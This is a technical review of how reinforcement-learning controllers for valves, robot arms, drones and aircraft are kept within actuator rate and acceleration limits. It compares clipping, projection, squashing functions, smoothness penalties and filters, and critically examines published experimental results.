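The direction of an action matters most for a robot arm, where the action's components together determine the path of the hand. When Hu and colleagues doubled the speed of simulated arms, 59.7% of the actions exceeded the simulator's original bounds. They widened the bounds so that clipping would not distort the paths. On their real robot, they limited movement to 35 mm and rotation to 60 milliradians per step.

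### Projection

Projection picks the allowed action closest to the requested one:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}_t} \lVert a - \hat a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of allowed actions. If every actuator has its own limits, the answer is the same as clipping each one, and there is no need for an optimiser. An optimiser becomes useful when a limit involves several actuators together. Suppose two valves share a supply pipe, and each may open by 1% per step but the two together by no more than 1.5%. If the policy requests +2% and +1%, clipping gives +1% and +1%, which breaks the shared limit. Projection gives +1% and +0.5%.

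Solving such an optimisation problem at every step can be slow when there are many actuators and the constraints are nonlinear. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the optimiser with a network trained to make the same corrections in one pass, so the guarantee holds only up to the network's learning errors. Because a rate limit is easy to enforce exactly, this approximation makes sense only for other constraints, with the network's output then clipped to the rate limit.

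### Adding the previous position to the state

A rate-limited agent needs to know where the actuator was one step ago. Suppose the temperature is 20 °C and the policy requests a valve opening of 50%. The limiter moves the valve to 31% if it was at 30%, but to 69% if it was at 70%. The steady-state temperatures for openings of 31% and 69% are 19 °C apart. An agent that observes only the temperature could therefore make the same request at the same temperature and see warming one time and cooling the next.

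Standard algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Engineers restore it by adding the previous applied action to the state:

$$\tilde s_t = (s_t,\ a_{t-1}).$$

The plant's next state depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the new stored action is $a_t$, so the pair contains everything needed for the next step. This works only if $s_t$ fully describes the plant. For the polymer reactor, Durkin and colleagues gave the agent seven measurements and error signals plus the current settings of both actuators, for a total of nine inputs.

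The stored value should be the actuator's true position if a sensor measures it. Suppose the fallback controller moves the valve from 50% to 80% and the learning controller then resumes. A limiter that still stores 50% would allow only commands between 49% and 51%, so the valve would jump by about 30 percentage points in one step.

### Requested and applied actions

When the limiter changes an action, the training data could contain either the requested action or the applied one. Suppose the cooling loop is at steady state with the valve at 50%, and the policy requests 80%. The limiter applies 51%, and the temperature falls by 0.08 °C over the next 10 s. If the log contains only the request, opening the valve by 30 percentage points appears to cool the loop by 0.08 °C, when it would actually cool it by 2.3 °C. A model fitted to such records would underestimate the valve's effect by a factor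 of 30. The error may go unnoticed until an engineer loosens the limit or reuses the data to train another controller.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point more generally. A critic (the network that estimates long-term reward) learns the value of what the plant did if it trains on applied actions. If it trains only on requested actions, its data pair an outcome with an action that did not produce it whenever the requested and applied actions differ.

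Training on requests can still be sound if the engineer treats the limiter as part of the plant. The critic then learns the value of *requesting* 80% with the limiter in place, which is a well-defined quantity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with treating the limiter as part of the policy, where the critic trains on applied actions and the policy update accounts for the limiter's formula. It proves that the best achievable performance is the same in both cases.

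Learning can stall under either approach, because many requests lead to the same action. From 50%, requests of 52, 80 and 100% all move the valve to 51%. If the limiter counts as part of the plant, an accurate critic gives all three the same value, so training does not favour any of them. If the limiter counts as part of the policy, a small change to any of these requests does not change the applied action, so the update is zero. Even if the best next position were 50.3%, the training signal would not move a request of 80% towards it.

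A real critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can provide enough slope for learning to continue. Markgraf and colleagues found signs of this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives a single action for each state, treating the safeguard as part of the plant usually worked better than the alternative, which failed to converge in some runs. With A2C, an algorithm that learns the value of states but not of individual actions, the two approaches are mathematically identical.

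A common remedy is to reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to $\lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the requested and applied actions. This penalises only requests beyond the limit, whereas a penalty on increments discourages all fast movement. With similar remedies, the version that treats the safeguard as part of the policy matched or beat the other version, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The extra time went into differentiating through an optimiser, so simple clipping should avoid most of it.

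It is a mistake to mix the two approaches by training the critic on applied actions but updating the policy as if the plant had received the actions the policy requested. The update then depends on the critic's estimates for actions beyond the limit, which never appear in its training data. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, tested this combination alongside the two consistent approaches. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs on three simulated robots.

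| Critic trains on | Policy update treats the limiter as | Two-joint arm | Running robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| applied actions | absent | −4.7 | 4,108 | 2,138 |
| requests | part of the plant | 17.8 | 5,826 | 3,409 |
| applied actions | part of the policy | 19.1 | 7,053 | 2,837 |

The mixed method came last on all three, although all the methods scored about the same on a hopping robot. These experiments limited torque and power instead of rates, but the choice of what to record is the same for rate limits.

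### Smooth squashing and DD-SRad

With smooth squashing, different policy outputs always give different actions, so the update does not drop to zero at the limit. The policy produces an unbounded number $u_t$, and an S-shaped function compresses it into the allowed range. A simple version for one actuator is

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \Delta \tanh(u_t),$$

where $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The learner can use the applied action throughout. This version still needs a clip near the position limits.

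For several actuators, Kasaura and colleagues proposed radial squashing, which pulls the whole action vector towards a central point. One way to adapt it to rate limits is to squash all the increments into a ball, but the ball's radius can then be no larger than the tightest limit, which also slows the faster actuators. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) developed DD-SRad, short for dynamic decoupled spherical radial squashing, to avoid this in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*. It treats each actuator $i$ separately:

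$$a^i_t = a^i_{t-1} + R^i\,\frac{u^i_t}{\sqrt{1+(u^i_t)^2}}, \qquad
R^i = \begin{cases}\min(\Delta^i,\ a^i_{\max}-a^i_{t-1}) & \text{if } u^i_t>0,\\ \min(\Delta^i,\ a^i_{t-1}-a^i_{\min}) & \text{if } u^i_t<0.\end{cases}$$

The actuator stays where it is when $u^i_t = 0$. The fraction always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the actuator never moves by more than $R^i$. By definition, $R^i is no larger than either the rate limit or the distance to the position limit ahead, so both limits hold whatever the network outputs.

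Suppose the cooling loop also has a fan. The valve is at 50% and may change by up to 1% per step. The fan is at 98% of full speed and may change by up to 5% per step.

| Network output (valve, fan) | New valve opening | New fan speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50.71% | 99.41% |
| 1, −1 | 50.71% | 94.46% |
| 3, 3 | 50.95% | 99.90% |

The fan can slow down by its full 5% but speed up by only the remaining 2%. A single radius small enough for the valve's limit would restrict the fan to 1% per step in both directions.

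The mapping has side effects. The fan approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a valve that must shut tightly needs an extra rule. Noise also becomes lopsided near a position limit. If the network output for the fan is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the fan speeds up by 1.4% or slows down by 3.5%, so it slows by about 1% per step on average. Large outputs can also stall learning, because at $u$ = 3 the action responds to a small change in $u$ only about 3% as strongly as at $u$ = 0. Liao and colleagues add a small penalty on $u^2$ to prevent this.

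Smoothness also helps with SAC, an algorithm that rewards the policy for varying its actions and therefore needs the probability density of each applied action. A short formula gives this density under DD-SRad, whereas clipping maps all requests beyond the limit to a single value, where the density is infinite.

### How DD-SRad performed

Liao and colleagues tested the mapping on four simulated robots with 3 to 17 joints, training each robot five times with SAC and five times with TD3. The table gives average rewards under unequal rate limits, with the standard deviation across runs. In the last two columns, the limiter clips each joint and the critic trains on requests, with or without a penalty for exceeding the limit.

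| Robot and algorithm | DD-SRad | tanh version | Clip with penalty | Clip alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SAC | 3,112 ± 788 | 2,719 ± 174 | 1,998 ± 125 | 1,517 ± 137 |
| Ant, TD3 | 4,260 ± 176 | 3,484 ± 781 | 2,917 ± 289 | 1,998 ± 282 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,620 ± 215 | 4,868 ± 267 | 5,204 ± 176 | 5,191 ± 346 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,498 ± 203 | 5,313 ± 341 | 5,291 ± 119 | 4,420 ± 117 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 4,290 ± 682 | 4,205 ± 231 | 3,796 ± 59 | 1,798 ± 246 |
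| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 4,329 ± 529 | 4,000 ± 318 | 3,641 ± 681 | 1,484 ± 1,042 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,610 ± 183 | 2,334 ± 276 | 2,319 ± 208 | 1,278 ± 165 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,312 ± 384 | 2,712 ± 228 | 3,256 ± 196 | 849 ± 251 |

DD-SRad has the highest average in every row, and a version with a single radius comes last in five of the eight. DD-SRad's large lead over clipping alone is convincing. Its lead over the tanh version, which uses the same $R^i$ and differs only in the squashing function, is less secure because it is often smaller than the variation between runs.

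Liao and colleagues attribute this lead to the gradient of tanh, which fades faster than that of DD-SRad as $u$ grows, but this explanation is incomplete at best because tanh has the larger gradient at the same applied action. When the increment is at 90% of its limit, the gradient is 19% of its maximum with tanh and 8% with DD-SRad.

In the original results, the column "CV" gives the variation between runs, not constraint violations. The baseline shown here as clipping alone was labelled "Post(QP)", which suggests an optimiser, but its listed settings describe a separate clip for each joint. Clipping and projection by an optimiser give the same actions when each joint has its own limit, but the experiment does not test projection under shared limits.

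Liao and colleagues also state that DD-SRad matched an unconstrained agent, which is hard to reconcile with their results under looser limits. With SAC, loosening the limits raised the Ant's reward from 3,112 to 4,199 and HalfCheetah's from 4,290 to 5,925. The Humanoid's reward was higher under the "tight" limits than under the "wide" ones, but its tight limits average 0.52 per step and its wide ones 0.40, so the labels are the wrong way round for most of its joints.

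They then simulated two commercial humanoid robots in more detail, with rate limits derived from the manufacturer's specifications. The 10-joint Unitree H1 walked on rough ground and the 13-joint G1 on flat ground. Each result comes from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Method | H1 reward | H1 episodes with a fall | G1 reward | G1 episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
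| DD-SRad | 37.1 | 48.7% | 5,473 | 0.3% |
| tanh version | 34.6 | 58.7% | 5,145 | 2.2% |
| Clip with penalty | 23.1 | 70.2% | 5,213 | 5.7% |
| Clip alone | 19.5 | 88.0% | 4,954 | 0.0% |
| Single radius | 0.8 | 100% | 1,312 | 91.0% |

Every method kept every command within its rate limit, yet even with DD-SRad the H1 fell in almost half of its episodes. The comparison included no robot without a rate limit, so it does not show whether the limit made falls more or less likely. Both sets of tests measure reward and compliance with the limit, and neither was designed to test stability.

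### Why acceleration limits need look-ahead

Under a plain rate limit, an actuator within its position limits can always stay where it is, so it always has an allowed action at the next step. An acceleration limit removes this option, because a moving actuator needs time to stop.

Suppose the example valve's increment can change by at most 0.2% from one step to the next. The valve has just opened by 1% and stands at 99%. It must open by at least 0.8% in the next step, which takes it to 99.8% and breaks no limit. But in the step after that it must open by at least 0.6%, which would take it past 100%, so no allowed action is left. To stop in time, the valve has to start slowing at 98%, since it will travel another 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2% before it comes to rest. A limiter that checks only the next step would not detect the problem until the valve reached 99.8%, when it is too late to stop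 within the limits.

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, solved this problem for robot joints. They also limited jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because high jerk shortens the life of joints and can set a robot vibrating. For each joint, their method calculates the highest acceleration after which the joint can still brake and reach its position limit at zero speed. A similar calculation gives the lowest safe acceleration. The policy's output $m$, between −1 and 1, then selects a value from the safe range:

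$$a_{t+1} = a^{\text{low}} + \frac{1+m}{2}\left(a^{\text{high}} - a^{\text{low}}\right).$$

Here $a$ stands for acceleration. The policy's inputs include each joint's position, speed and acceleration, since all three determine how soon the joint can stop.

The calculation also has to allow for the time between decisions. The motion-planning library Reflexxes assumes that the controller can change the acceleration at any moment. At 300 decisions per second, its movements were almost identical to those of the new method. At 10 per second, its movements exceeded the position limit.

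Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move as fast as possible and generated 1,000 trajectories with each trained policy. With their method, no trajectory broke a position or speed limit at 240 decisions per second. An agent that received no reward when it broke a limit still did so in 52.7% of its trajectories. A penalty that grew gradually as the arm approached its limits reduced this to 8.0%, but the arm's average speed was only 0.51, compared with 0.91 for their method, which guarantees the limits, and 0.92 for the best possible motion. The penalty slowed the arm because it discouraged motion near the limits, where the fastest motions occur.

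In a second task, the arm had to keep a ball in place on a moving plate. It succeeded in 99.4% of attempts at 20 decisions per second but in only 0.5% at 240. A ball-balancing policy trained at 20 decisions per second also worked on a real robot. At 240 decisions per second, the joint controller smoothed out the rapid commands and the ball reacted late, so the agent had trouble connecting its actions to their effects. The guarantee covers only the commanded acceleration, and this smoothing can make a joint's actual acceleration differ from it.

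A simpler solution for a slow valve is to set the agent's position limits 2% inside the physical ones and brake the valve as hard as its acceleration limit allows whenever it crosses them. The valve then stops before it reaches the physical limit, but it loses 2% of its range at each end.

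## Penalties and filters that encourage slow actions

Penalties train the policy to avoid fast movements, and filters smooth its output. These methods can greatly reduce oscillation and power use, sometimes while improving tracking. Unlike a limiter, however, they usually don't guarantee that any particular step stays within a limit.

### A penalty in the reward

The simplest soft method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each increment:

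$$r'_t = r_t - c\,(u_t-u_{t-1})^2.$$

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) used a penalty of this form in a simulated reactor where microalgae produce the pigment lutein. The agent sets the nitrate feed and the light intensity, and the penalty discourages abrupt changes in either.

The constant $c$ scales the penalty. Opening the cooling valve by 10% in one step incurs a penalty of $100c$, whereas ten steps of 1% incur $10c$ in total. If the faster movement earns more than $90c$ in extra reward, the best policy is to open the valve in one step. A larger $c$ makes such jumps rarer, but it also discourages corrections that the loop needs. The agent learns about the penalty only by incurring it, so the penalty has no influence on the first actions of an untrained network. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization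 for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier findings that such penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

Starting from a competent controller avoids the worst early jumps. In *A practical reinforcement learning control design for nonlinear systems*, Hassanpour, Corbett and Mhaskar (2025) pre-train their agent using an existing model predictive controller, which chooses actions by optimising over a model's forecasts. The agent then improves its policy while running the process. This McMaster University group had used the approach before, and the 2025 version modifies the reward to cover limits on the process outputs and on how fast the inputs change.

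In a simulated pH neutralisation process, the agent outperformed the original controller and satisfied all the constraints. This result is encouraging because the process is strongly nonlinear, but the reward did not make violations impossible. Under a disturbance outside the simulated conditions, the reward gained from a fast movement could still exceed the penalty.

### A smoothness term in the policy's training

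A reward penalty reaches the policy only indirectly, through the critic. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, instead put smoothness directly into the policy's training objective. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

$$J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \mu(s_t)-\mu(\bar s_t)\rVert,$$

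where $J$ is the usual objective and $\mu(s)$ the policy's preferred action in state $s$. The temporal term, weighted by $\lambda_T$, penalises differences between the preferred actions in successive states. The spatial term, weighted by $\lambda_S$, compares the preferred action with the one for a slightly altered state $\bar s_t$, which makes the policy less sensitive to measurement noise.

The CAPS tests used a real quadrotor drone whose controller had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates. The comparison included Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with an elaborate reward for smoothness. The smoothness score combines the frequencies in the control signal with their amplitudes, and a lower score means smoother control.

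| Controller | Mean tracking error | Average current | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8°/s | 7.6 A | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9°/s | 4.6 A | 0.37 |
| Both terms | 9.3°/s | 4.9 A | 0.16 |

With both terms, the drone drew 79% less current than with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered this error acceptable for flight, and all ten of their independently trained controllers were fit to fly. CAPS may not be the only cause of these results, because they also simplified the reward.

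The CAPS penalty applies to the policy's output before the algorithm adds exploration noise. A policy that always outputs a 50% valve opening incurs no temporal penalty, but white noise added to that output still makes the valve jump at every step.

Too much smoothing can also prevent the agent from learning a good policy. *L2C2* (2022) explains that the temporal term makes each action similar to the next along the whole trajectory, which biases the policy towards a single constant action. Ahn and colleagues reduce this problem by raising the penalty steadily from zero during training. Across ten combinations of simulated task and algorithm, their method lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average without loss of reward. On a four-legged robot trained with SAC, the average reward was 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with the gradual increase.

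Ahn and colleagues state that they want a smooth final policy, not smooth behaviour throughout training. Their schedule would protect a real machine least at the start, when the network is untrained.

Another variant, Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the increment, so it encourages gentle acceleration more than low speed. A valve that opens by a steady 5% per step would incur no penalty, even though it moves at five times the example limit.

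A penalty's effect also depends on whether it is applied in the reward or in the policy's training. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that removing the smoothness penalties from the reward increased rapid action changes in 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. Replacing them with CAPS improved tracking the most but restored only part of the lost smoothness. Grad-CAPS suppressed rapid changes more consistently.

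### Why meeting a limit on average is not enough

A designer can also state the desired limit as a constraint and let the algorithm find the penalty weight. If $g_t$ measures the size of the latest increment and $\varepsilon$ is its permitted value, a common update is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(g_t-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. Violations raise the penalty weight and quiet steps lower it. This saves the engineer from guessing a weight, but the increase comes only after the actuator has already moved too fast.

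Many methods of this kind aim to satisfy a constraint on average over the policy's behaviour. Suppose the cooling valve's average movement must not exceed 1% per step, and it moves by 0.5% at every step except one. How large the remaining move can be depends on how the designer calculates the average.

| Quantity averaged | Largest jump in 100 steps | Largest jump in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the increment | 50.5% | 100% |
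| Square of the increment | 8.7% | 87% |
| Fourth power of the increment | 3.1% | 9.8% |

All these sequences satisfy the average limit, although a limiter would allow no jump above 1%. A jump of 50% immediately changes the loop's steady-state temperature by 25 °C, and changes the actual temperature by 3.8 °C within the next 10 s. Higher exponents penalize large jumps more heavily, but a longer averaging period allows larger ones.

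Mowbray and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this type satisfies its constraints only in expectation. Their method is designed to keep the plant's state within limits throughout a batch with a chosen probability. This is stricter than requiring the same probability at each step. With one step every 10 s, a valve that stays within its limit on 99.9% of steps still exceeds it about nine times a day.

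### Filtering the output

A low-pass filter passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. The simplest version moves the actuator a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the way to the requested position at each step:

$$u_t = u_{t-1} + \beta\,(\hat u_t-u_{t-1}).$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, a request to open the valve from 50% to 100% moves it by 5% in the first step. To guarantee at most 1% per step for every possible request, $\beta$ must be 0.01. The filter's time constant is then nearly 17 minutes, so even a 1% correction is slow, whereas a rate limiter would make it in a single step. The filter's guarantee is therefore usable only if small corrections can be slow. However, the filter's phase lag does not depend on the size of the movement, so small test disturbances are enough to reveal it.

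Adding a filter to a trained policy can cause oscillation because the policy learned to control the plant without the filter's lag. Mysore and colleagues use a simple tracking problem in which each action is added to the plant's current value. The ideal action equals the remaining error, so an unfiltered controller reaches the target in one step.

Starting from an error of 1, a filter with $\beta$ = 0.5 produces errors of 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.125. The plant overshoots because the filter is still applying part of the earlier correction when the error reaches zero. If the filter instead delayed every action by one step, the errors would be 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, repeating indefinitely, and a delay of two steps would make the errors grow.

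Mysore and colleagues observed similar behaviour when they filtered a trained network's output. An exponential moving average, which works like the formula above, caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which combines a fixed number of recent outputs, caused a complete loss of control. They had tuned the filters on a conventional controller, and good behaviour on that controller did not guarantee that the filters would suit the network.

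An agent trained with the filter in place can adapt to it, provided the agent observes the filter's memory. For the simple filter, this memory is the previous applied action, which a rate-limited agent also needs as an extra input. Mysore and colleagues found that training without this history could fail completely, and that including it worked on simple tasks but not on their drone.

### A flight controller that learns its own penalty weight

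Li and van Kampen (2025) combined a smoothness penalty with a filter in *Improving Action Smoothness for a Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System*. Their revised version, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization*, adds the adaptive weight and describes the flight controller mentioned earlier for its low thresholds.

The controller starts with small random network weights and learns during a 40-second simulated flight. It must move one control surface so that the vehicle's angle of attack (the angle between its nose and the oncoming air) follows a sine wave of ±10° with a period of 10 s. The outer-loop network outputs a pitch rate (how fast the nose should rise or fall), and the inner-loop network then outputs a surface angle to achieve it.

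**The incremental model.** The agent predicts the next change in the vehicle's motion from the latest changes. For the pitch rate $q$, angle of attack $\alpha$ and surface angle $\delta$, the model is

$$\Delta q_{k+1} \approx \Delta q_k + h\,(F\,\Delta\alpha_k + G\,\Delta\delta_k).$$

The agent re-estimates $F$ and $G$ from new data at every step. A similar equation predicts the angle of attack. The sign of $G$ shows which way the surface turns the nose. If the estimate of $G$ has the wrong sign, the policy update goes in the wrong direction. In the simulation, the estimates settled after about three seconds.

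**The increment constraint.** For each network output $u$, the agent compares its current command with the command that the same network would give in the predicted next state:

$$g_k = \tfrac{1}{8}\,(u_k-\hat u_{k+1})^4 \le \varepsilon.$$

The chosen $\varepsilon$ of $1.25\times10^{-9}$ corresponds to 0.01° of surface movement per step. Most of the reported figures imply a step of 1 ms, although 10 ms also appears in the setup. At 1 ms the threshold is 10° per second, one-sixtieth of the actuator's maximum speed. The outer network's threshold is 0.01°/s per step for its pitch-rate command.

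Each network has its own penalty weight, which follows the update rule given above. The weight can rise quickly but falls very slowly because $g$ contains a fourth power. One step at ten times the threshold raises the weight as much as 9,999 motionless steps lower it.

Li and van Kampen also suspend the update of the penalty weight when $g$ is very large, so that wild movements early in training do not distort it. For the surface command, this happens above about 0.54° per step, close to the actuator's limit of 0.6°, so the most abrupt commands do not raise the weight at all.

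In one variant, a filter smooths the pitch-rate command from the outer network to the inner one, delaying slow changes by about 0.07 s. The inner agent treats the filtered command as an external target, while the outer agent trains on an angle-of-attack model that omits the filter. Both training models therefore have a complete state without extra inputs for the filter's memory. The simulated vehicle's control loop still contains that memory, and Li and van Kampen rely on the short control step to keep its effect small.

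### Do slower actions always cost tracking accuracy?

Li and van Kampen compared the unsmoothed controller with three settings of the inner loop's update rate $\eta$, and with a filtered version of the setting that smoothed least. They measured smoothness during the last 20 seconds of learning. They then froze the networks and tested them on stepwise commands in seven scenarios, with aerodynamic coefficients up to 30% above or below their normal values.

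| Controller | Mean change in surface command per step | Smoothness score relative to baseline | Mean tracking error in the seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing (baseline) | 0.281° | 100% | not reported |
| $\eta$ = 0.0044 | 0.598° | 4.5% | 0.147° |
| $\eta$ = 0.0044, with filter | 0.0024° | 0.6% | 0.077° |
| $\eta$ = 0.00448 | 0.0022° | 0.04% | 0.277° |
| $\eta$ = 0.0045 | 0.0024° | 0.09% | 0.047° |

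The mildest penalty greatly improved the smoothness score but doubled the average increment. The baseline probably made fewer but much larger jumps, which contain a wide range of frequencies. An engineer who wants to limit actuator speed should therefore measure increments directly rather than rely on a frequency score.

These results show that slower actions do not always reduce accuracy. The controller with $\eta$ = 0.0045 moved the surface command about 245 times less per step than the one with $\eta$ = 0.0044, and its tracking error was 68% lower. Adding the filter to the $\eta$ = 0.0044 controller roughly halved its error and reduced the standard deviation of the error across the scenarios from 0.067° to 0.011°. However, the filter's extra lag added some oscillation.

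Smoothing can help because a network that reacts too strongly to small errors moves the actuator more than necessary. The baseline's outputs reached their limits at errors of only about 0.1° in angle of attack or 0.1°/s in pitch rate, so its commands switched between extremes. Near these limits, changing the network's weights barely changes its output, so the baseline almost stopped learning. The penalty kept the networks in a range where they could still learn, and after about 15 s they moved the control surface by no more than 6° either way.

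The smoothing was too strong with $\eta$ = 0.00448. Brief peaks in the commands kept raising the penalty weight after the other weights had levelled off. The surface then responded too slowly near the extremes of the target angle, and the resulting errors led to more abrupt commands. The final tracking error was almost six times that of the best controller, while the average increments were only 10% smaller.

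The three update rates differ by just over 2%, yet the middle one gave the worst tracking. Li and van Kampen acknowledge this sensitivity, and all their controllers started from the same initial weights. The experiment is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it offers little help in choosing $\eta$. It also gives no numerical tracking result for the baseline, although the plots show large errors during learning. The test with altered aerodynamics omits the baseline, so the paper does not measure any gain in robustness over it.

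On the drone, by contrast, CAPS saved power but increased tracking error. A reasonable explanation for both results is that smoothing improves accuracy when it removes unnecessary switching but reduces accuracy once it delays useful corrections.

### What the boundedness proof covers

Li and van Kampen prove that the errors in the network weights eventually stay within a bound. The proof covers a constant penalty weight, whereas the tested controllers adapt theirs. It also assumes that the cost at each step is bounded. Because that cost includes the squared tracking error, the proof assumes that the tracking error cannot grow without limit, and so it cannot establish that the vehicle is stable.

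The proof requires persistent excitation, meaning that the signals must vary enough to reveal how the vehicle responds. In the simulation, this variation came from the moving target and from small added movements of the control surfaces, which faded out over ten seconds. These added movements made the actions rougher when the controller was least trained. The proof also requires the learning rate to stay below a limit that shrinks as the penalty weight grows, so stronger smoothing may require slower learning. Li and van Kampen note that these limits are difficult to check for their two-loop controller with a filter.

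The simulation assumes the agent measures the full state without noise. On a real vehicle, sensor noise would make the commands vary even in steady flight. The model's coefficients describe a vehicle that settles by itself when its control surface is held still, so the results provide little evidence about unstable aircraft. Li and van Kampen warn that a random initial policy can cause oscillation and recommend starting from a safe policy trained in advance.

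### When a soft method is enough

A soft method is enough when the aim is to reduce wear, heat or power use and an occasional fast movement does no harm. For Mysore and colleagues' drone, for example, the motors' average load mattered more than any single command. A soft method can also be enough for an agent that only adjusts setpoints, if a lower-level controller already limits the actuators.

A hard limit is necessary when a single step could cause damage or when a safety calculation relies on the limit. The cooling loop's 3 °C bound and the time allowed for its alarm are no longer valid if the valve exceeds its limit even once. A hard limit is also necessary early in training on a real machine, because a penalty has had little time to influence the policy.

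A penalty and a hard limiter work well together, as Liao and colleagues showed in robot tests that combined clipping with a penalty. For the cooling valve, a penalty could apply to changes above 0.5% per step while a limiter caps them at 1%. The penalty encourages the policy to stay below the hard limit, which reduces the lag that a saturated limiter adds. If the limiter acts often in the logged data, the engineer should strengthen the penalty or check whether the limit is too tight for the load.

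## Exploring within the limit

An agent learns about a plant only from the actions it tries, and a rate limit slows its movement from one action to the next. The limit makes exploration gentler on the equipment, but the agent needs longer to try an actuator's whole range. The extra time depends on the agent's exploration strategy.

### What the limiter does to random noise

Suppose a policy requests a valve opening of 50% and adds the white noise from the earlier example ($\sigma$ = 10%, every 10 s). Without a limit, the valve jumps by about 14% per step. With a limit of 1% per step, it moves 1% towards almost every request and rarely arrives before the next request replaces it. The valve therefore wanders slowly around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2.5%. When $\sigma$ is several times larger than the limit $\Delta$, this standard deviation is roughly $0.8\sqrt{\Delta\sigma}$, so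 quadrupling the noise only doubles it.

With the limit, the valve's increments are about a fourteenth as large, but the standard deviation of the temperature falls only from 1.4 °C to 1.0 °C. The loop has time to respond to slow movements, whereas most of the fast ones cancel out.

However, the agent learns less about the plant's fast behaviour. At a period of 60 s, the limit allows the valve to swing by at most 1.5% either way, which moves the temperature by only 0.1 °C. Sensor noise can easily hide a change that small. The missing knowledge matters little while the agent stays under the same limit, because it can't make fast movements, but it matters more if an engineer later loosens the limit and relies on a model the agent fitted to slow data.

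### How long a random walk takes

If the policy outputs increments, nothing pulls the valve back to a preferred position. Random increments then produce a random walk:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

Each increment has a variance of $(2\Delta)^2/12 = \Delta^2/3$. The increments are independent, so their variances add up, and after $n$ steps the standard deviation of the valve's position is

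$$\Delta\sqrt{n/3}.$$

For this spread to equal a range of width $W$, the walk needs

$$n = 3\left(\frac{W}{\Delta}\right)^2 \text{ steps}.$$

This is also roughly the average time a walk takes to go from one end of the range to the other if the position limits keep it inside. The table compares the walk's time with that of a steady sweep at full speed.

| $\Delta$ as a share of $W$ | Steps for a random walk | Time with 10 s steps | Steps for one sweep |
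|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 50 minutes | 10 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 3.3 hours | 20 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 3.5 days | 100 |

The last row describes the example valve exploring its full range. If the engineer confines it to a range of 20%, exploring that range takes just over three hours (second row). Halving the range cuts the time to a quarter, and halving $\Delta$ quadruples it.

Shorter control steps also slow the walk. With a fixed limit $R$ per second, the spread after a time $t$ is $R\sqrt{ht/3}$, where $h$ is the length of a step. In one hour the example valve spreads by 11% with 10 s steps and 3.5% with 1 s steps. *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in robots, which white noise at a high action rate effectively locks in place.

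The agent can explore much faster under the same limit if it keeps moving in one direction for a while. If it picks a direction at random and moves at full speed for $m$ steps before picking again, the spread after $n$ steps is $\Delta\sqrt{mn}$. With $m$ = 10, the valve takes about 1,000 steps to spread over its full range, or less than three hours instead of three and a half days. The agent also learns more about the time constant from longer runs, because by the end of a 100 s run the temperature is about 2.4 °C from the steady state for the current opening, compared with about 0.5 °C in the ordinary walk.

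A single sweep is faster still, but if the heat load rises steadily during it, a model fitted to the data may include the resulting warming in the valve's effect. Several sweeps in both directions reduce this risk.

### Google's three-hour experiment

Lazic and colleagues used the random walk above to learn how a Google server floor responds to its fans and valves. Every 30 seconds, each fan speed and valve opening moved up or down by a random amount of at most $\Delta$, and software clipped the new setting to a permitted range. Their model initially predicted that nothing would change, and they refitted it as measurements arrived. Exploration lasted three hours, or 360 steps, which would give each setting a standard deviation of about 11$\Delta$ without clipping.

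The rate limit was meant only to spare the hardware, so for safety the team relied on the position range, which they took from historical data. Where no such data exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. One peer reviewer of Lazic and colleagues asked whether the rate limit was the only safety measure during exploration, or whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points. The question is fair because a rate limit alone does not confine the actuators.

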